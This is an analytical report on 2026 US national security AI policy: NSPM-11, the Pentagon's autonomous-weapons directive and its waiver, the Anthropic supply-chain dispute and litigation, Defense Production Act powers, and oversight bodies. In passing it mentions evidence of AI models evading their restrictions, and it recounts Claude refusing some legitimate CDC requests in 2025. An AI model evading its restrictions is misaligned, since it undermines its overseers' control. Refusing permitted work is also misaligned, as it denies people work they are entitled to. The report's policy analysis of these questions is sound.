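Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw NSPM-11's testing requirement and surveillance ban as a cautious turn from the administration's earlier hands-off approach, and linked the shift to evidence of AI models evading their restrictions. Klare and EPIC disagree in large part because Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's earlier statements, while EPIC compared it with Biden's framework, which had already required testing. Even on Klare's comparison, the change is smaller than it looks, because M-25-21 had required civilian agencies to test high-impact AI since 2025.

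Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, gave mixed assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change". Horowitz approved of keeping humans responsible for military AI, an idea with support in both parties, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. Horowitz thought a system based on human accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks.

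Horowitz is right about continuity in the principles, since both presidents wanted lawful use, testing and a responsible chain of command. There is much less continuity in the procedures, because the published text of NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the framework's list of high-impact uses or its rules on waivers. Horowitz could still turn out to be right about the procedures, depending on what the governance policy contains.

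Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was more favourable and saw NSPM-11 as an attempt to require both speed and safeguards. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, also welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical staff. But Nguyen thought NSPM-11 left open who decides what counts as lawful use: the company that makes a model, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. For the NSA's model, the executive branch's own lawyers would normally decide first, and a court could correct them only if a case reached it.

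Nguyen wants Congress to write the surveillance ban, the testing and accountability requirements and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into defence and intelligence legislation. Horowitz also urged Congress to keep paying attention to national security AI through the yearly defence bill. NSM-25, a presidential memorandum, lasted less than 20 months. A president could not rescind a statute with a memorandum, although a statute would not guarantee compliance.

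## Waivers for urgent military need in the US autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has been in place since 2012, through three changes of president, and has lasted much longer than NSM-25. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense grants a waiver for urgent military need.

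### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override but that do not need the operator's consent to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single vehicle or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but an order to attack any tank of a certain model would not be specific enough.

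The distinction can be hard to apply in battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person chose.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude have helped troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran. A model that only suggests targets to planners probably falls outside the directive, even if the planners approve its suggestions within seconds.

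Every weapon the directive covers must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that this does not require manual control. A commander may have exercised enough judgment by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are there and launching a drone that picks its own targets. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, because a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has far less time to think than a team planning an air strike.

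Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person selects each target or target group. The directive does not require this, and its approval process for autonomous weapons would have little purpose if it did.

### The two reviews and the tests

The first review comes before formal development, when a project moves from maturing its technology to building the weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the weapon within the time and area its commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary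 legal review.

The second review comes before fielding, or making the weapon available for real operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. This time the reviewers look for results, including tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A prototype also needs this approval before troops use it in combat. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require both reviews again.

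The testing rules are separate and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, test the weapon against a realistic adversary and check that later changes have not damaged its safety features. The directive requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no maximum error rate.

### Weapons that skip review

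Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones and target equipment rather than people. This exemption suits weapons like the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a radio.

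The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon is capable of more autonomy. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril could plausibly count as autonomous, but operators reportedly make the final decision to attack. A drone like this can be exempt from review if the department does not intend it to have an autonomous mode.

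The department is supposed to document its reasons for this classification, and commanders may not later use an exempt weapon autonomously without approval. But the directive's working group of officials and military staff advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a military service or agency asks, so a service that is confident in its own answer need not consult it.

### What the waiver lifts

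Any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary decides. The other reviewers do not have to agree, so an under secretary could request a waiver even if the Vice Chairman thought the weapon was not ready.

The waiver removes the need for the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not lift the requirements for testing, operator training, human judgment or a legal review, and the law of war still applies. An untested weapon would therefore break the directive even with a waiver.

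Suppose the Army has developed a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without human approval. Testers have tried it in open desert, but a war breaks out in a region full of towns, where launchers may be parked beside lorries of a similar size. In an ordinary review, the three officials could refuse to approve the drone until the Army had tested it among civilian traffic. With a waiver, the Army would still have to run "realistic" tests, but it could decide for itself that the desert trials were realistic enough. The Pentagon's independent testing office might disagree if the drone were on its oversight list, but the directive gives the office no veto over fielding.

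Commanders must also use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing, which would be a good reason to keep this drone out of towns. But the officer applying the rule would be the one who urgently needed the launchers destroyed.

The directive does not define urgent military need, set a time limit on a waiver, or require anyone to review the weapon afterwards. A weapon could therefore stay in service for years without the approvals that were waived. By contrast, police in the EU who start using an unassessed AI system in an emergency must request authorisation during or after the use.

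Much therefore depends on how a Deputy Secretary understands urgency. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo is not about waivers, but an official who took it as a guide could find an urgent need in any competition with China, even in peacetime.

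### What is known of its use

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, more than six years after the directive took effect. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation seems more likely, because in early 2025 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory.

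The department became less open after the 2023 update. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through the review process. Spokespeople repeatedly refused to comment on particular systems. In August 2023, one senior official said the process had started but the details were "not unclassified".

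No waiver is on the public record, but given this degree of secrecy, that is weak evidence that none exists. The department could publish yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming a weapon. Its reason for refusing to discuss particular systems does not apply to totals.

### A real control or an easy exit?

Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the "significant loopholes" that the 2023 directive kept from the original. Critics also object to the directive's undefined terms. Because it does not define how much human judgment is appropriate, it is hard to show that a weapon allows too little.

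Supporters see the directive's flexibility as deliberate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the update, found no need for a broad rewrite and noted that the department and a national commission on AI agreed. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

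That trust has some basis. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and may hit friendly troops, so commanders have reasons to reject it. They have less reason to do so when the likely victims are civilians in another country. The review requirement may also have influenced designs even if no one completed a review. A company that wants a quick sale has a reason to leave target selection to a person, since a semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior approval. This would fit the 2019 statement, but so would a lack of suitable technology.

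The two criticisms reinforce each other. The vague standard is easier to defend when three senior officials must apply it to a particular weapon and sign the result. A waiver removes their review but leaves the standard vague, so the service that wants the weapon largely decides what "appropriate" means.

### What Congress has added

Congress has made the department report more about the waiver but has not restricted it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.

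Under the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the department must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. It must describe the weapon, explain why it issued the waiver and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

| Question | Under the directive | Added by Congress |
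|---|---|---|
| Who invokes it? | Any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman | No change |
| On what grounds? | Urgent military need, which has no definition | The department must give the committees its reasons |
| Who must approve? | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | No change |
| How long does it last? | No limit | The notice must state an expected duration, which is not binding |
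| Who learns of it? | The directive requires no notice outside the department | The defence committees, within 30 days |
| What follows a refusal? | The weapon needs both approvals as usual | No duty to report the refused request |

Thirty days is quick for a weapon that will be in service for years, but a weapon the military needs next week, such as the missile-hunting drone, could fly hundreds of missions before the committees read about it. The committees cannot cancel a waiver themselves, although Congress could cut the weapon's funding.

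Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to tell the committees when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring a notice of each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Congress is also not told of every decision that a weapon needs no review, so an official could attract less attention by classifying a drone as semi-autonomous than by requesting a waiver for it.

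### The defence bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go much further by putting the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text is based largely on a Democratic bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee's text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it does not aim to stop autonomous weapons.

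The bill spells out more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets. A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help the services learn from one another's mistakes.

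The committee's bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The 2024 national security framework had a similar prohibition until Trump rescinded it. The bill does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate text does not directly address the waiver. If Congress required the reviews by statute and allowed no exception, the Deputy Secretary would have trouble waiving them under a mere directive. The department could reply that Congress had adopted the existing process, including its waiver. It would be better to settle this in the text than during a war. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write the reviews into law while letting the department depart from them when there is good reason.

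The House version is less detailed. It would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

Neither version appeared to have become law by early December 2026. The House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's text. The last Senate action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists is the 23 July withdrawal of a motion to take up the bill. Congress usually passes a defence bill every year, but negotiators could still drop or weaken the AI provisions. If this Congress ends in January without passing one, the next will need to start with a new bill.

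Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons to begin operating by October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

### The overdue update

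NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June asking what changes officials were considering. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy in this field might be outdated within six months.

The department did not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. The delay may be just a missed deadline. The department cleared both the 2012 and 2023 versions for public release, so a secret replacement would break sharply with that practice. The defence committees might learn of a new version before the public does, because of the 30-day notice that Congress requires.

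The duty to report waivers will also apply to any successor directive. However, an update could exempt more weapons from review, which would reduce what the committees learn. The department would have to report that change once, but after that it would have no waivers to report for the newly exempt weapons, because they would not need any.

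## Contracts and compulsory powers over AI companies

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, but it has less control over the limits an AI company writes into its contracts or trains into its models. To remove those limits, officials must persuade the company, compel it or replace it. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to persuade Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, then threatened to compel it, and finally set out to replace it.

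### Where a company's limits matter

A usage limit in a contract adds little when the law already forbids the same use. For example, a clause against wiretapping without a required warrant only repeats the law. The limit matters when the law permits a use, or when legislators wrote the law before anyone could have imagined the use. A contract that allows "any lawful use" removes the company's limits in those cases.

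Lethal autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon's directive allows, are one example. Surveillance is a less obvious one. If an agency lawfully held billions of scattered records of Americans' purchases, journeys and public posts, a model might assemble them into a profile of each person in a city over a weekend. The agency would have collected nothing new, so a law that restricts collection might not apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to an email quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

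Anthropic restricts its commercial models by training them to refuse some requests, running software that detects harmful activity and can intervene, and making customers agree to a usage policy. The military version, Claude Gov, had weaker protection. Its monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

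These two limits therefore depended on Pentagon officials choosing to honour a contract. If an office had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. That made the limits a fairly weak safeguard, but a government lawyer asked to approve a prohibited use would at least have had a written reason to object.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations until late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the military, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

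That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services.

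Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

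Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The ban soon affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it.

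The Pentagon wrote its formal justification afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, signed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo later published by The Information, Amodei told employees that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". The memo is poor evidence of what the contract contains, because Amodei was angry and runs a rival company. Hegseth's January policy is better evidence. It required "any lawful use" terms in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted them in some form.

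A technical safety layer could still block a request as someone makes it, which Anthropic's two limits could not do. Its value would depend on who controls the settings. A customer entitled to every lawful use could complain each time the software blocked one, and the company would then have to loosen the filter or defend a limit it had agreed not to impose.

### Two supply-chain laws, two rulings

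Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but differences in their wording affected the litigation.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from a 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | The Defense Secretary | The head of an agency |
| Who might cause the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of covered information technology |
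| What must officials do first? | Consult, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress | Make a similar written finding, after giving the company notice and a chance to respond |
| Can they act before hearing the company? | The law requires no hearing, though the Constitution may | Yes, if an urgent national security interest requires it |
| Where can the company sue? | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
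| Who won in 2026? | Anthropic, in August | The Pentagon, in September |

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael's memo had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. But the government could not dispute that Anthropic was unable to access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers then argued that a company the government no longer trusted might deliver a sabotaged update.

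Lin also found procedural failures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the only assessment came from Michael. Hegseth had to discuss in his letters to Congress the less intrusive measures the department had considered, but he discussed none. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond.

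The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis. The law firm Wiley's note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The ban could therefore still deter customers until a judge blocked it.

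The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that a recent dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract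 term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts drew very different conclusions from similar facts. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin emphasised that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Katsas thought a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation helped justify the Pentagon's doubts. Lin also described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

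Katsas's argument is somewhat persuasive for restrictions trained into a model, because nobody can list in advance everything the model will refuse. It is weaker for the two limits in dispute, which were contractual and could not make Claude stop working during an operation.

The 2018 law's urgency clause let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. The D.C. Circuit found this fair because the department promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it afterward. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. That is hard to reconcile with a threat too urgent to allow a few days' notice, although a military at war may have needed time to replace a tool it distrusted.

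In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. A broad reading would threaten safety training most, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If openly disclosed refusals can count as "manipulation", an agency could exclude a company because of a safeguard. The ruling may not go that far, since the judges also relied on the contract dispute.

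On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request still appeared to be pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's order stops agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and cancels Hegseth's boycott.

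### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress makes the law, the president commands the armed forces within it, and an unelected technology executive should not add further rules. The best evidence for the charge is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits, and no commander facing incoming missiles would want to do that.

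Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It presented the two limits largely as facts about its product, because it had trained and tested Claude and knew how the model failed. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to certify an engine for a type of aircraft without claiming command of the air force. This comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was also political. Amodei had written that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values even when the technology works.

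Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while a fellow at the America First Policy Institute supported the government.

Hegseth had a good argument for buying from someone else, since a customer may insist on a product without conditions, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. That argument does not justify making Anthropic lose customers with no connection to the military as well. Anthropic gave evidence that the government's actions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if a court reinstated them. A company facing losses that large may give up a limit it considers necessary for safety, and its competitors will see this.

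The government is also right that a private contract is a poor way to decide how a country fights or surveils its citizens. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and another company could drop all of them for a large enough order. But restricting use to what is "lawful" is adequate only where the law addresses that use.

### Can the government make a company change its model?

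The supply-chain laws let agencies stop buying a product and keep it out of their subcontracts. They cannot force a company to change anything, so any pressure to change the product comes from the threat of lost business.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, goes further by letting the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and perform them ahead of their other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The Act suits cases in which the government wants priority in buying more of an existing product, such as ammunition or ventilators. The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic was over the terms of sale, since the company was already willing to sell Claude.

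The government could most easily defend an order to supply the same Claude Gov model without the two contractual limits, because no engineer would have to change anything. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. Officials might reply that Anthropic had already rewritten that policy for the military, so its terms were negotiable.

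Even a successful order of this kind might not get the Pentagon what it wants. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way could refuse to sort protesters by their opinions even if the contract allowed it.

The government would then have to order Anthropic to retrain the model, which is much harder to justify under the Act. The same Commerce rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude model without those principles does not exist. Officials could respond that Anthropic already makes tailored versions, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic would probably add a First Amendment claim, arguing that choosing a model's values is a form of expression. In practice, the Pentagon would also have to rely on unwilling engineers to do delicate work, and it would have limited means of checking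 the result.

Hegseth instead designated the company a security risk, so no court had to decide these questions. Lin still counted the threat of an order against the government, because it implied that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk. If a president does issue such an order, the first ruling may come in an emergency, when judges are least inclined to interfere with the military.

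### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

Three months after the break with Anthropic, Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called this the memorandum's most striking provision, because a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own.

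The military has good reason to want this clause, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a targeting or translation system in the middle of an operation. But withdrawal is also a safeguard, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a commercial model can take it offline the same day. Under NSPM-11, the company would have to tell the agency and wait for approval while the faulty model stayed in use. The clause changes little for Claude on classified networks, because Anthropic could not access those copies anyway. It could matter more for models that a company runs on its own servers.

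It is less clear whether the clause forbids usage limits like Anthropic's. A customer's promise not to do something does not give the supplier a "capability" to prevent it, at least in the technical sense. Trained refusals fit the wording better, because they can stop an official from using the system for a particular task. Read literally, the clause could even cover a model's refusal to help make a nerve agent, which the White House probably did not intend. The governance policy that was due in September could settle the question.

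Agencies enforce the clause by cancelling contracts. The Defense Secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other relevant agencies must, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency can terminate a contract "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform and may leave it liable for extra costs, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. NSPM-11 does not define a pattern of conduct. One refusal to sign a contract is probably not a pattern, but an official seeking to terminate might treat three months of negotiation over the same two limits as one.

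Agency heads may create a process for exceptions when they need to keep working with such a company. An exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. The White House's examples include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The memorandum requires no report to Congress or the public, and does not address whether an agency can renew an exception.

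An exception under NSPM-11 can preserve a safeguard, whereas most waivers release someone from one. An agency could use the exception to keep buying from a company that insists on its own limits. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the memorandum allows a waiver for it. Under such a waiver, the company's limits would last only as long as the agency needed that model.

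NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers quickly, to reduce that need. Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as a hedge against any one company becoming a choke point. Having several suppliers protects the military if one goes bankrupt or suffers a cyberattack. It also makes each supplier easier to replace, so a company that objects to a use of its model has less bargaining power than Anthropic had in 2025.

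### The same powers can add safeguards

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to require companies to report on the training of the most powerful AI models. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and give the government the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

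The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the main threshold for models. The government could therefore have learned of a new cluster well before its owner used it to train a model that also required a report.

This duty gave officials information that they might otherwise have had only if a company chose to share it, but it did not let them block a model or order changes to it. The legal objection, similar to Anthropic's later one, was that a law about military production was a strange basis for supervising commercial software. The order's defenders had the easier case, because requiring a company to report on its products is a much smaller demand than telling it what to make. The duty ended without a vote in Congress when Trump revoked the order, less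 than 15 months after Biden signed it.

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill might still find the review hard to decline, because the same government buys AI, controls exports and had recently blacklisted a leading developer. That pressure could produce useful testing, but an outsider could not easily tell whether a company took part willingly.

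The administration has also used an export-licence letter to control AI models. Under export law, the Commerce Department can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a specified product or destination, without first changing the published rules. This lets officials act within days if they learn that a model could help foreign hackers or weapons programmes. Other companies may not know what triggered the letter or whether they will receive one for their own models.

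By October, the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to the framework and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question affects safety directly, because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. If American rules stopped a company from giving the institute early access, a framework meant to add a review could prevent the institute from doing its own.

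A licensing system with public rules would let a company argue that it had met the standard, and let outsiders see whether officials had applied the same test to friendly and critical companies. Officials have some reason to keep parts of the framework secret, since a list of dangerous capabilities could help someone looking for them. That risk hardly justifies withholding the list of covered developers or the deadline for a decision.

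The powers used to remove Anthropic's limits and those used to add reporting and review depend on similarly broad judgements by the executive. Officials decide what promotes national defence, which security interests are urgent and which companies have shown a bad pattern of conduct. They can also change their minds quickly. In April 2026, weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a security risk, senior White House officials were discussing working with the company on Mythos.

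Little of the government's reasoning becomes public unless somebody sues. Lin could examine Michael's memo because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its records in court. The companies that had to report their training runs had no reason to sue when Trump ended that requirement, and members of the public who wanted to keep it probably had no right to sue.

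## What oversight remains inside an exemption

When nobody outside the government can sue over an exempt AI system, only people with access to government secrets can check it. In the United States, six kinds of overseer have at least some of that access, but few can order an agency to do anything.

| US overseer | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their agency's records, though some department heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Nothing; they recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
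| Intelligence and armed services committees | Secret briefings, budgets and reports | Witnesses and documents, by subpoena; anything more usually needs a vote of Congress |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The government's applications and its reports of its own violations | Limits on the surveillance it approves, or an end to it |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | Nothing; it advises and reports |
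| Pentagon's operational testing office | Test plans and results for the weapons on its list | Changes to test plans, but it has no general veto over fielding |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records it needs for audits, with weaker access to intelligence agencies | Nothing; it recommends changes |

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. If the NSA used a model to flag Americans' messages as threats, its inspector general could demand the error rates and interview the analysts. But that post was vacant in early 2026, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an analysis by the ethics watchdog CREW.

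President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in the first days of his second term, and another ten resigned or lost their jobs over the following year. At the end of 2025, 29 of the 72 federal inspector general posts were vacant, including 55% of the 38 that the president fills. Some of these vacancies predate Trump.

Inspector general offices still have staff and money. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reported that their combined funding was $3.9 billion, but warned that acting heads may feel they lack the authority to pursue investigations forcefully. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* argued that inspectors general had gone quiet about the administration's misconduct. This claim is hard to check for the intelligence agencies because their inspectors general classify many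 of their reports.

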